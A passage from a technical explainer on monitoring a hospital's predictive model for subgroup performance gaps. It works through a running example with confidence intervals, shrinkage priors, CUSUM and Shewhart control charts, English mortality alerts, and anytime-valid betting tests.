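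An interval around the corrected variance needs a second correction, because the usual method, the bootstrap, resamples the data many times and recalculates the variance each time, which adds more noise. In simulations with 100 groups that performed equally well, nominal 95% intervals for the once-corrected variance never contained the true value. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" intervals contained it at least 99% of the time in those simulations, and about 93% to 95% of the time when the groups differed. On the US census data, sensitivity appeared to differ clearly by race and by age under the ordinary method, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

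The corrected variance describes the groups as a whole, so one badly served group among twenty good ones would barely change it, and it does not identify that group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure for each subgroup, the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the near end of the gap's confidence interval. If the model catches 18 of 30 cases in group B while its rate for group A stays at 0.80, the gap is 20 points with a simple 95% interval of 2 to 38, so the excess is 2 points. If it catches 21 of 30 in group B, the interval includes zero, so the excess is zero. This avoids counting noise as unfairness, but a tiny group that the model serves terribly will usually score zero too.

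### Borrowing information from other groups

Another way to reduce noise is to use data from the other groups when making the estimate for the small one, which is called pooling or shrinkage. A Bayesian model does this through a prior, which describes the values that are plausible before the new data arrive. For sensitivity, the prior can be expressed as a set of imaginary earlier patients.

Suppose group B catches 18 of 30 positives, an observed sensitivity of 0.60. From the other groups, the hospital adopts a prior worth 100 positives at 0.80, as if it had already seen the model catch 80 of 100. The new estimate is

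(18 + 80) / (30 + 100) = 0.75

and the probability that group B's true sensitivity is below 0.70 is about 8%. With a flat prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the same data give a probability of about 89%. The choice of prior decides whether the hospital sees an emergency or an ordinary bad month.

The flat prior produces more false alarms than the pooled prior but detects deterioration sooner. Suppose the alarm fires when the probability that sensitivity is below 0.70 reaches 80%. While the true sensitivity is 0.80, the flat-prior alarm fires in about 3% of months and the pooled alarm almost never does. If the model deteriorates and catches 18 of 30 positive cases every month, the flat-prior alarm fires in the first month, while the pooled alarm fires only in the sixth, even with all the data accumulated by then.

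Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) explain that estimating each group from its own data is unbiased but noisy, while giving every group the overall figure is stable but generally biased. Their method lies between the two and uses the data to set the amount of pooling. On several datasets it was always competitive with earlier methods, and in some settings with combined attributes it was much more accurate. Adding summary figures from even one other organisation that used the same model improved it further. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites similar gains for subgroups in clinical trials and notes that regulatory guidance has proposed such methods.

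An average over groups can hide how shrinkage affects an unusual one. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) assessed subgroups with atypical treatment effects separately, because shrinkage is expected to bias their estimates more. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found in simulations of school assessments that the 95% intervals of a standard pooled model contained the true value 72% of the time when groups were alike, but only 50% when they differed. The intervals of a method that adjusts how much information it borrows contained it 93% of the time in both cases.

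These findings are compatible. Pooling improves the typical estimate but worsens the estimate for a group that really is different, which is the group a subgroup alarm is meant to find. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how different a group could plausibly be. A prior equivalent to 100 positive cases at a sensitivity of 0.80 implies that true sensitivities usually lie within about 4 points of 0.80. Under that prior, 0.60 is five standard deviations away, so a hospital that adopts it has nearly ruled out a sensitivity that low before looking at the data. Data from only two groups aren't enough to determine whether that is reasonable.

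A sensible compromise is to describe and rank groups with pooled estimates, but run the alarm on each group's own data. If the two disagree, as they do for 18 out of 30, the hospital should show both figures and review the missed cases.

### Minimum counts and longer windows

Many organisations leave out groups below a minimum size, which they often set as a number of people. For sensitivity, the relevant count is positive cases, because sensitivity is calculated only from those. Fifty patients from group B would include about five positives, and the smallest detectable gap would be about 50 percentage points.

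The usual formula also fails when counts are very small. If the model catches all five of five positives, S(1 − S) is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the estimate were certain. Yet a model with a true sensitivity of 0.80 would catch all five about a third of the time. Ferrara and colleagues use the normal approximation only when a group and its comparison group each have at least 30 people with each decision, and otherwise use a Bayesian test with a flat prior. The same rule for sensitivity would require at least 30 caught and 30 missed positives. At a sensitivity of 0.80, group B would need about 150 positives, or five months of data, to meet it.

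A minimum count is best used to choose the method or to trigger a warning. Using it to decide which groups appear in the report leaves out the smallest ones, and Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

A longer window increases the count. For the running example, the table's third column covers the case with no true gap, and the fourth uses the usual 80% power.

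| Window | Positives in B | Chance that a 10-point rule fires falsely | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 | 9% | 21 points |
| 3 months | 90 | 1% | 12 points |
| 6 months | 180 | under 0.1% | 9 points |
| 12 months | 360 | practically zero | 6 points |

Averaging over a longer window delays detection. If group B's sensitivity suddenly falls by 20 points, a rolling six-month average will fall by only about 3 points after the first month and will take three months to fall by 10. A monthly figure would, on average, show the full fall at once. A hospital could run both checks, using a short window with a wide margin for sudden failures and a long window with a narrow margin for gradual ones, though each additional check adds false alarms.

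### Combinations of attributes

Combining attributes shrinks the groups quickly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients. Analysts often drop such small groups or merge them into an "other" group, which can combine people whom the model treats very differently.

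Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 subgroups from six attributes, not including age, that a European audit might cover. If the hospital's 430 monthly positives were spread evenly over that many subgroups, each would get about one positive every six months.

Herlihy and colleagues deal with this by pooling along shared attributes. Their regression estimates a figure for older Hispanic women partly from other women, other older patients and other Hispanic patients. It also includes a term for the specific combination, in case the group differs from what those attributes predict. Six patients are too few to estimate that term well, so the group's figure rests mostly on the shared attributes. This works poorly when the harm is specific to the combination, as when a model works for women and for Black patients in general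 but fails for Black women.

The subgroup that comes out worst in a search looks bad partly by chance, for the same reason that the largest gap is biased. Ha (2022), in *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems*, describes a search that uses earlier results to decide which subgroup to label next. It found the worst subgroup in census data after about 100 evaluations. Neher and Wolfson, whose method repeatedly splits patients to find badly calibrated subgroups, treat the resulting estimates as exploratory and check them on separate data. In one heart-attack dataset, they found that requiring at least 50 patients per subgroup gave a reasonable balance between keeping subgroups and getting repeatable estimates.

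A small group needs more time to produce evidence, but that isn't a good reason to relax its margin, because a given gap is no less harmful to its members. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. Group B is 13% of the hospital's patients, so a 20-point gap would count as 2.6 points. Himmelreich and colleagues object, convincingly, that this lowers the standard for the people whom fairness checks are supposed to protect. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population could never trigger an alarm, even if the model were wrong about every member. The rule also gives an organisation a reason not to collect more data on minorities.

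### Reporting "cannot tell"

*KAISEN* notes that a clean audit result can mean that there is no disparity, that the audit looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and that the printed output looks the same in each case. The monitor should therefore have a third status besides "alarm" and "no alarm". The hospital can set it by comparing the 95% interval for the gap with its margin:

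- the whole interval is above the margin: the gap is too large;
- the whole interval is below the margin: no gap of that size exists;
- the interval includes the margin: cannot tell.

If both groups have an observed sensitivity of 0.80 after one month, the interval for the gap runs from about −15 to +15 points. With a 10-point margin, group B's status should be "cannot tell", even though the two figures are identical. After three months of equal figures, the interval is about −9 to +9 points, so the hospital can rule out a gap of 10 points. For this reason, *KAISEN* reports the minimum detectable gap next to each observed gap.

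A month in which the model catches only 18 of 30 cases in group B also gets the status "cannot tell", because the interval for the gap runs from 2 to 38 points. The two months need different responses, so the report should include the estimate and the interval as well as the status.

When the data can't settle whether a model is acceptable, the response depends on who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues compare an optimist, who considers a model acceptable until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who requires proof that it works. Suppose the minimum acceptable sensitivity is 0.70 and the model catches 24 of 30 positive cases in group B. The paper's one-sided 95% limits give a plausible range of 0.68 to 0.92. The optimist raises no alarm, but the pessimist does not accept the model for group B, even though its performance has not changed since release.

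Most alarms follow the optimist's rule, which can reward an organisation for having little data, because a poorly measured group rarely triggers an alarm. Himmelreich and colleagues did not see this effect when they gave models more data from standard test sets, because performance tended to improve as well. They suggest that the pessimist's rule may suit riskier uses. A hospital might use the pessimist's rule before release and whenever it extends a model to new patients, and the optimist's rule for routine monitoring.

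For some groups the wait is impractical. If a group has two positives a month, detecting a 10-point gap would take more than five years. The hospital should then state in its reports that the monitor cannot protect this group, review each missed case, and ask other hospitals that use the same model for their figures.

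## Control charts and the time between false alarms

The intervals and tests in the last section assess one window of data at a time, but monitoring repeats the check. If the hospital checks group B every month for long enough, ordinary variation will eventually cross any limit. In industrial quality control, the organisation therefore first decides how often it can tolerate a false alarm. It expresses this as the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm, and uses it to set the alarm limit.

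The average run length takes the place of the 5% significance level in an ordinary test. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that when we don't know how likely a fault is to begin at any given time, the mean time to a false alarm is well defined but the probability of one isn't. There is no standard value for the average run length, and Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) point out in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* that the acceptable level varies considerably between applications.

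### Limits at three standard errors

A control chart plots a statistic over time, with limits that mark its normal range. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, usually has limits three standard errors from the expected value. Group B's monthly sensitivity has an expected value of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.073, so the lower limit is 0.80 − 3 × 0.073 = 0.58. The alarm fires when the model catches 17 or fewer of the month's 30 positives.

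This happens by chance in 0.3% of months, or about once in 27 years, according to an exact binomial calculation. The fixed 10-point rule in the last section had roughly a 70% chance of a false alarm in any given year. But the Shewhart chart is slow to detect a moderate fault, because it uses only one month of data at a time. If sensitivity fell to 0.60 and the model caught exactly 18 of 30 positives every month, the alarm would never fire, although a year of such results would be overwhelming evidence of a fault. With ordinary variation around 0.60, the alarm takes 2.4 months on average to fire. If sensitivity falls only to 0.70, it takes about a year.

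Feng and colleagues recommend Shewhart charts for isolated errors, which affect a single observation. For a sustained shift, they suggest methods that combine evidence over time, including the CUSUM.

### Adding up small deviations

The CUSUM, or cumulative sum chart, keeps a running total of evidence for deterioration. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. After each new observation, the total is:

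X(new) = max(0, X(old) + W)

W is the score for that observation, and the alarm fires when X reaches the limit h. Taking the maximum with zero resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. Without this reset, a long good period would build up a large negative total, and a later fault would have to offset it before the alarm could fire.

To choose the scores, the hospital has to name two miss rates, one for normal performance and one for a fault it wants to detect. For group B, take 0.20, the rate at release, and 0.40. The score is the logarithm of how much more likely the observation is under the second rate:

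- missed positive: W = ln(0.40 / 0.20) = +0.693
- caught positive: W = ln(0.60 / 0.80) = −0.288

A miss is twice as likely if the model has deteriorated, so it adds to the total. A catch is only three-quarters as likely, so it subtracts a smaller amount. Here is the calculation for ten positives in a row, starting from zero.

| Positive | Result | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | caught | −0.288 | 0 (restart) |
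| 2 | missed | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | caught | −0.288 | 0.405 |
| 4 | caught | −0.288 | 0.118 |
| 5 | caught | −0.288 | 0 (restart) |
| 6 | missed | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 7 | missed | +0.693 | 1.386 |
| 8 | caught | −0.288 | 1.099 |
| 9 | missed | +0.693 | 1.792 |
| 10 | missed | +0.693 | 2.485 |

When the true miss rate is 0.20, the total changes by an average of 0.20 × 0.693 − 0.80 × 0.288 = −0.092 per positive, so it stays near zero. At a miss rate of 0.40, it gains an average of 0.105 per positive. The average change is zero at a miss rate of about 0.29. Choosing 0.40 therefore also creates a margin. A rise from 0.20 to 0.25 will rarely cause an alarm, but a rise to 0.35 eventually will.

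This chart compares group B with its own past. The hospital can also apply the same recursion to the gap between two groups, for example by adding up the amount by which each month's gap exceeds an allowance. Some measures, such as AUROC, have no value for a single patient, so the hospital has to calculate them for batches of patients and chart those figures.

### From the false-alarm requirement to the limit

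Suppose the model is working as intended. Because the scores are logarithms, a total of h means that the results since the last restart are e^h times as likely under a miss rate of 0.40 as under 0.20. On any one climb from zero, the probability of results that misleading is at most 1 in e^h. So the chart needs at least e^h climbs, on average, to produce a false alarm. Each climb uses at least one positive, which gives:

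average run length ≥ e^h

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) gives this bound and one for the delay. The tests by betting in the next section rest on a similar argument, and some of them also restart. If the hospital accepts one false alarm a year in group B, the required average run length is 360 positives, and h = ln 360, or about 5.9. Nine misses in a row, starting from zero, would set off the alarm.

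The expected delay is roughly the limit divided by the average gain per positive once the fault has begun:

5.9 / 0.105 = 56 positives, or a little under two months

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the CUSUM to a language model's output and explains how detection delay depends on the false alarm rate. Each observation after the change adds some evidence on average, and making false alarms rarer means requiring more evidence before raising an alarm. The fastest possible detector therefore needs about as many observations as ln(average run length) divided by the average evidence per observation. For the language model, each token (a word or part of one) supplied about 3.5 units of evidence, over thirty times as much as one positive in group B, so detection could take only a few tokens.

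Gary Lorden proved that the CUSUM reaches this minimum as false alarms become very rare (his work is surveyed in *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky 2024). George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal, meaning that no other rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. Both proofs assume that the hospital knows the distribution of results before and after the fault.

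The formulas are only approximate. Flynn and Yoo's bound guarantees an average delay of at most 74 positives for group B, even from the worst starting point. The e^h bound is much looser because it allows for climbs that last only one positive and end exactly at the limit, whereas real climbs last longer and usually overshoot. The table gives closer approximations for group B.

| Limit h | Guaranteed run length (e^h) | Approximate average run length | Average delay at a miss rate of 0.40 |
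|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 25 positives | 350 positives (1 year) | 25 positives |
| 4.0 | 55 positives | 830 positives (2.3 years) | 33 positives |
| 5.0 | 148 positives | 2,350 positives (6.5 years) | 42 positives |
| 5.89 | 360 positives | 5,800 positives (16 years) | 50 positives |

A hospital that wanted one false alarm a year and relied on the bound would get one about every 16 years. It would also take twice as long as necessary to detect a fault, an extra delay of 25 positives. At a miss rate of 0.40 instead of 0.20, that delay means about five additional missed patients per fault. Whether having fewer false alarms justifies those misses depends on how burdensome it is for the hospital to respond to an alarm.

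*Predicting the false alarm rate in multi‐institution mortality monitoring* (2011) uses the same kind of comparison, measuring the harm of a higher limit as the difference in the number of deaths relative to a limit with a 5% false alarm rate. It also finds that the false alarm rate often depends non-linearly on the limit, the number of patients and the expected death rate, which is why organisations generally set exact limits by simulation. They simulate many long runs of a model working as intended, record when each run first reaches the limit, and adjust the limit until the average time to reach it matches their target.

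A calculation can replace the simulation when the scores are simple. Steiner and colleagues divide the range from zero to the limit h into about 250 small steps, calculate the probability of moving from each step to every other, and solve the resulting linear equations for the average run length. For their own chart, which has a limit of 4.5, the bound guarantees an average of at least 90 operations between false alarms, but the calculated average is about 9,600.

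An average run length is also easy to misread because run lengths vary widely, much like the waiting time for a rare random event. With an average of one year, the chance of a false alarm within the first year is roughly 63%. With an average of 16 years, it is about 6% a year.

When the two charts have the same average run length between false alarms, the CUSUM's advantage over the Shewhart chart depends on the size of the fault. A CUSUM with a limit of about 6.4 would match the Shewhart chart's average of one false alarm in 27 years. It would detect a fall in sensitivity to 0.60 in 1.8 months on average, compared with 2.4 for the Shewhart chart, and a fall to 0.70 in between six and seven months, compared with twelve. A later section covers how well CUSUMs have detected subgroup gaps in simulations.

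### Adjusting for who the patients are

The scores above assume that every positive in group B is equally likely to be missed. If the hospital starts to admit patients whose disease is harder to recognise, the miss rate will rise and the alarm will fire, even if the model performs as well as before on each kind of patient.

Steiner and colleagues developed a solution for heart surgery, where the risk of death differs enormously between patients. They used records of 6,994 operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998, with 461 deaths within 30 days. From the first two years they estimated each patient's risk before surgery, using a standard score based on age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors. The estimates ran from 2.5% to 86%. Their chart then tests whether the odds of death are R times what they should be for each patient. With p as the estimated risk and R = 2, the scores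 are:

- patient dies: W = ln[2 / (1 + p)]
- patient survives: W = −ln(1 + p)

The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67, while the death of a patient with a risk of about 54% adds 0.26. Survival subtracts 0.02 for the first patient and 0.43 for the second.

Risk adjustment removed two signals that an unadjusted CUSUM had given. One, by early 1995, was for unusually good performance by trainee surgeons. Their death rate was 2.5%, far below the centre's average of 6.6%, but they received the straightforward operations, and a senior surgeon took over when serious difficulties arose. The other, before the end of 1994, was for poor performance by an experienced surgeon who took riskier patients. Without the adjustment, the centre would have spent time in both cases looking for a cause that didn't exist.

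The form of the score also affects how quickly a chart detects a change. A simpler chart adds up observed deaths minus expected deaths. With the same average run length of 9,600 operations, it took an average of 485 operations to detect a doubling of the odds, while the chart using log-likelihood scores took 215. At the centre's volume, these delays are about six months and eleven weeks.

For a predictive model, p can be the model's own predicted risk. The chart is then a calibration alarm, showing whether outcomes in group B are more common than the model predicts. In the earlier three-band example, the chart would stay near zero, even though an alarm on raw sensitivity would have gone off because group B's patients were healthier.

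This chart also uses every patient, including those without the outcome. If the hospital's 300 monthly patients in group B had the three-band score, each would supply about 0.023 units of evidence when the true odds were double the predicted odds. With an average run length of at least a year, or 3,600 patients, the expected delay is about ln(3,600) / 0.023, or roughly 350 patients, which takes five weeks. Like any calibration alarm, the chart needs a separate measure of how well the model distinguishes patients with the outcome from those without it.

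Risk adjustment accounts only for the factors it includes. The heart surgery score left out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries because surgeons could exaggerate both, knowingly or not, making their own results look better than predicted. Steiner and colleagues therefore recommend that an independent clinician examine the deaths behind each alarm. Adjusting for too much can also hide a real decline. If a hospital re-estimates group B's expected miss rate from recent data, a gradual rise in misses becomes part of the expectation and the alarm may never fire.

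### What breaks the guarantee

The average run length depends on the baseline, which the hospital has to estimate. Six months of data on group B contain 180 positives, so the estimated miss rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Suppose the chart assumes a miss rate of 0.20 but the true rate has been 0.23 all along, an ordinary error for that amount of data. With the limit at 5.89, the average run length falls from about 16 years to about four, even though the model has not gotten worse.

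Overestimating the baseline rate delays real alarms. If the true rate at release was 0.17 and it doubles to 0.34, the total rises by only about 0.046 per positive, less than half the planned speed. Steiner and colleagues run a second chart to detect improvement partly for this reason. When the second chart signals, the hospital should re-estimate the baseline because the first chart has become less sensitive.

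They also tested how much their results depended on the baseline. They resampled the 2,218 operations of the first two years (143 deaths) 1,000 times, re-estimated the risks each time, and redrew the charts. The trainees' results stayed within the limits even near the extremes of the resampled range. For the experienced surgeon, the upper end of the range briefly crossed the limit in mid-1995. Most subgroups would have fewer than 143 positives in their baseline, and even with that many, the conclusion for one surgeon was uncertain. A hospital can repeat this exercise for group B and choose a limit that gives an acceptable run length across the plausible baselines, though it will then take longer to detect a real change.

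Other methods need less prior knowledge. Feng and colleagues describe likelihood-ratio tests that work when some features of the data before or after the shift are unknown. Flynn and Yoo's method compares new observations with a stored sample from before any change, so the organisation doesn't have to specify the distribution before or after the change. But the method needs a lot of background data, which a small subgroup may not have.

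The other common problem is that the formulas treat positives as independent, but misses can cluster. A faulty scanner may affect everyone examined that week, an outbreak can bring in many similar patients, and one person may be admitted several times. In an extreme case, positives in group B come in successive pairs, and both members of a pair have the same result. The long-run miss rate is still 0.20, but misses arrive two at a time and add 1.386 to the total instead of 0.693. The average run length drops from about 16 years to about a year and a half.

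The hospital can reduce the problem by counting repeated admissions of the same patient once, or by charting weekly totals. For predictable patterns such as seasons, Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected value and monitoring the residuals, the differences between observed and expected results. When correlation remains, simulations should resample whole weeks or whole patients to keep the clusters intact, because drawing each positive independently would again ignore the correlation.

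### Mortality alerts in English hospitals

English hospitals have long experience with CUSUM limits. The Dr Foster Unit, a research group at Imperial College London, traces its system to inquiries into children's heart surgery in Bristol and the murders by the family doctor Harold Shipman. Bottle and Aylin (2008) described risk-adjusted CUSUM charts for deaths, readmissions and length of stay, which nearly 100 hospitals were using by then. Since 2007 the unit has also written to hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, when deaths for a particular diagnosis or procedure cross a high limit, with copies to the regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC).

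These charts monitor hospitals, but the calculation is the same for predictive models. Each chart compares deaths with the risks a statistical model predicts, so an alarm can mean that care is poor or that the model underestimates those patients' risk.

The system covers 122 diagnoses and procedures. Aylin, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of a national surveillance system for mortality alerts*, report that the unit sets the limit for a false alarm probability of 0.1% over 12 months, and adjusts it to each trust's volume and expected death rate. They describe this as one chance alert every 1,000 years, which applies to a single chart. A trust with 122 charts should expect one about every eight years. Across 154 trusts, the total is about 19 chance alerts a year. The system generated about 90 alerts a year, so roughly a fifth may have been due to chance despite the strict setting.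 (How to divide false alarms among many groups is the subject of a later section.)

Even when a chart crosses its statistical limit, the unit withholds the alert if fewer than five deaths were expected, if the trust received an alert for the same condition in the previous nine months, or if the coding of the condition is in doubt. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, of which the unit sent 654.

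The best-known success was at Mid Staffordshire, a trust that had six alerts for a range of conditions and procedures within the first eight months. The alerts helped to trigger an inspection that found "appalling" failures in emergency care, and a public inquiry followed.

Cecil and colleagues also examined the CQC's records for 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The CQC asked trusts to investigate 154 of them, with these results:

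| Finding | Share of the 154 investigations |
|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 69% |
| Problems with the coding of records | 50% |
| Failings in care that may have affected outcomes | 25% |
| Unusual patients only, or no improvement needed | 13% |

The 69% is weak evidence that the alarms identify bad care. Reviewers knew that an alert had occurred, which may have led them to look harder for problems, and nobody reviewed comparable records at trusts without alerts. Cecil and colleagues cite an earlier study that found avoidable deaths in every hospital it sampled. The 25% is closer to measuring what an alarm is meant to detect, but it has the same weakness. Trusts with repeated alerts for the same condition were less likely to report deficiencies in care than trusts with a single alert (52% against 75%). One would expect the opposite if repeated alerts indicated a persistent problem.

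Aylin and colleagues found that the relative risk of death fell by 58% on average in the nine months after an alert, but they don't claim that the alerts caused the fall. An alert is triggered when deaths are unusually high, partly by bad luck, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The alerts do seem to contain some real information, since trusts with alerts had fewer nurses per bed and fuller wards. In a survey of 78 trusts, most views of the system were favourable, but respondents on average slightly disagreed that alerts were valid and reliable signals of problems in care.

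In the same records, the median time from crossing a limit to the letter was 15 weeks, because the data had to arrive and the unit reviewed each alert. Investigations that included a review of patients' notes took a median of 364 days. If the response took this long at the hospital in the running example, a CUSUM that detects a fault in two months would be of limited use. Before the hospital accepts more false alarms to detect faults a few weeks sooner, it should check whether it can save more time by getting outcomes sooner and deciding in advance who will review them.

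## Tests that stay valid at every look

If the hospital runs an ordinary 5% test on group B every month, using only that month's patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Testing all the data collected so far reduces the problem, because successive tests share most of their data, but doesn't remove it. For a two-sided 5% test on normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five equally spaced looks, 19% after ten, 25% after twenty and 37% after a hundred. This chance keeps rising towards 100%, so an organisation that keeps checking will eventually flag a model that has nothing wrong with it.

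Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the effect of repeated checks using 1,000 sequences of yes-or-no results. An ordinary confidence bound, designed to be wrong 10% of the time, kept to that rate when they checked it once at a sample size chosen in advance. When they rechecked it as results came in, the share of sequences with a false alarm soon passed 10%.

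One remedy is to divide the 5% among the looks, for instance 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The total then never exceeds 5%, but the tenth look gets only 0.005%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds corrected this way did not narrow as data accumulated. Shares that shrink more slowly worked better, but the bounds were still wider than bounds designed for continuous checking.

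An anytime-valid test is designed for continuous checking. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level, no matter how often the hospital checks the results or when it decides to stop.

### Betting against the model

The usual way to build such a test is to imagine someone who bets that the model is failing. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For group B, where the model misses 20% of positives at release, the game goes as follows:

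1. Before seeing the next positive's result, the bettor stakes part of the current wealth on a miss. The stake can depend on all earlier results.
2. If the model misses the positive, the bettor wins four times the stake. These are fair odds for an event with a 20% chance. If the model catches the positive, the bettor loses the stake.
3. The bettor carries the new wealth into the next bet.

Suppose the bettor always stakes a quarter of their wealth. A miss doubles the wealth, and a catch multiplies it by 0.75. While the model works as intended, the average multiplier is 0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 1, so wealth does not grow on average. No other staking plan would change that, because the odds are fair. If the miss rate rises to 0.40, the average multiplier becomes 1.25, so large wealth is evidence that the model is not working as intended.

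The alarm limit comes from Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville. While the model works as intended,

probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the limit is 1/0.05 = 20. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. The game is fair, so average wealth is still at most 1. If more than one bettor in twenty reached 20, their winnings alone would bring the average above 1. The number of looks does not enter into this argument, so the limit stays at 20 for daily or yearly checks. (For *k* groups, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, give the standard limit as *k*/α, and the next section covers better ways to combine groups.)

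The multipliers 2 and 0.75 are the likelihood ratios behind the CUSUM scores in the last section. Log wealth is therefore the same running total without the restart at zero. At a miss rate of 0.40 it gains 0.105 per positive on average, so if the fault is present from the start, the expected delay is about

ln 20 / 0.105 = 29 positives

or one month. Five misses in a row at the start would be enough on their own, since they take the wealth to 32.

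Like the CUSUM's run length, this guarantee depends on the baseline. If the true miss rate at release was 0.23 instead of 0.20, the upper bound on the lifetime chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Clustered misses also make the odds unfair, so the hospital should treat each cluster of related patients as a single bet.

### Betting on the gap between two groups

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use the same idea to test whether a model treats two groups equally. For sensitivity, each bet compares a positive from group A with one from group B. Score a caught positive as 1 and a missed one as 0. The wealth is then multiplied by

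1 + λ × (A's score − B's score)

where λ is the bet, between −0.5 and 0.5. A positive λ is a bet that the model serves group A better. The game is fair whenever the two groups have equal sensitivity, whatever its level, so the hospital does not need a baseline figure.

Group A has about 13 positives for each one in group B, so the bettor waits for the next positive in group B and compares it with the average of the group A positives that arrived since the last one. With sensitivity at 0.80 in group A and λ at 0.5, a miss in group B multiplies wealth by about 1.4 and a catch by about 0.9. If group B's sensitivity were 0.60 from the start, wealth would reach 20 after about 42 group B positives.

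That calculation assumes the bettor knows which way to bet. Chugg and colleagues instead start with a bet of zero and adjust it after every result, using a formula called the Online Newton Step. The expected time to an alarm is then at most proportional to

(1/Δ²) × ln[1/(Δ²α)]

where Δ is the true gap. Halving the gap therefore takes at least four times as much data. To allow a margin, the bettor subtracts it from the difference in scores, and Δ in the formula becomes the amount by which the gap exceeds the margin. To cover gaps in both directions, the bettor plays two games with half the money in each, which doubles the limit to 40.

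They compared this with a conventional test that waits for a batch of predictions, tests it, and repeats. One dataset, on credit default, had a gap of 3.4 percentage points between people with and without university education. Another, from the US census, had a gap of 9 points between people with and without eyesight problems in predictions of public insurance coverage. They ran each setting 300 times with the unfair model and 300 times with a version that had the gap removed.

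Without a correction for repeated testing, the conventional test raised far too many false alarms. It was sometimes the fastest, but only at settings where it wrongly flagged the fair model more than half the time. Halving the error allowance after each batch mostly fixed the false alarms but made the test slower than the betting test. The betting test stayed within its set false alarm rate and was almost always the fastest when the tests were compared at the same rate.

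In another experiment, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for 400 steps and then switched to the unfair one. Every method took longer, and betting still did better than the corrected conventional test. These results are good reasons to replace repeated ordinary tests, but they don't show that betting is better than a CUSUM, because the experiments compared it only with tests designed for a fixed sample.

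### Confidence bounds with a tolerated decline

Podkopaev and Ramdas start from a practical complaint about monitoring. Many tests fire when the incoming data change at all, even if the model still works well. Their own test fires only when the model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount:

lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance

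The lower bound is a confidence sequence, so it holds at every look simultaneously. The hospital calculates the upper bound once, from data collected before release. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

This accounts for the uncertainty in the baseline, which the simple bet on group B did not. If group B's measured miss rate over a six-month baseline is 0.20, the upper bound on its true rate is about 0.26, by the normal approximation. With a tolerance of 5 points, the hospital would have to show that the current miss rate is above 0.31. Because the baseline period is short, a true rise from 0.20 to 0.30 would probably never cause an alarm.

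Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They distorted the images in several ways and ran each version 50 times. Undistorted images caused no decline. Among the distortions, only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, though it looks the least serious to a person. In a second test, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the researchers measured how often the set contained the right one. With a 5-point tolerance, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused an alarm. A test for any change in the images could correctly have raised an alarm for every distortion and every level of fog.

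When performance drifts, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a fault that starts late raises that average slowly. If group B has 360 positives at a miss rate of 0.20 and the rate then jumps to 0.40, the average takes another 120 positives, or four months, to rise by 5 points. No test of that average can detect the fault sooner except by chance, however precise its bounds are.

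### Why a healthy year delays the alarm

The simple betting test has the same weakness, but more severely. While the model works well, the bettor's average wealth stays at 1, but only because a few bettors get very lucky. A typical bettor loses almost everything. At a miss rate of 0.20, log wealth falls by 0.0915 per positive. After a year, or 360 positives, it has fallen by about 33, leaving a wealth of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

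If the miss rate then rises to 0.40, the bettor has to win all of this back before reaching the limit:

(33 + 3) / 0.105 = 343 positives

So a fault that takes a month to detect at release takes more than eleven months to detect a year later.

**Adaptive bets.** A bettor who stops betting heavily when the model does well loses much less. Chugg and colleagues use a bound showing that, if the Online Newton Step sets the bets, wealth after *t* bets is at least 1/*t*, or 1/360 after 360 bets.

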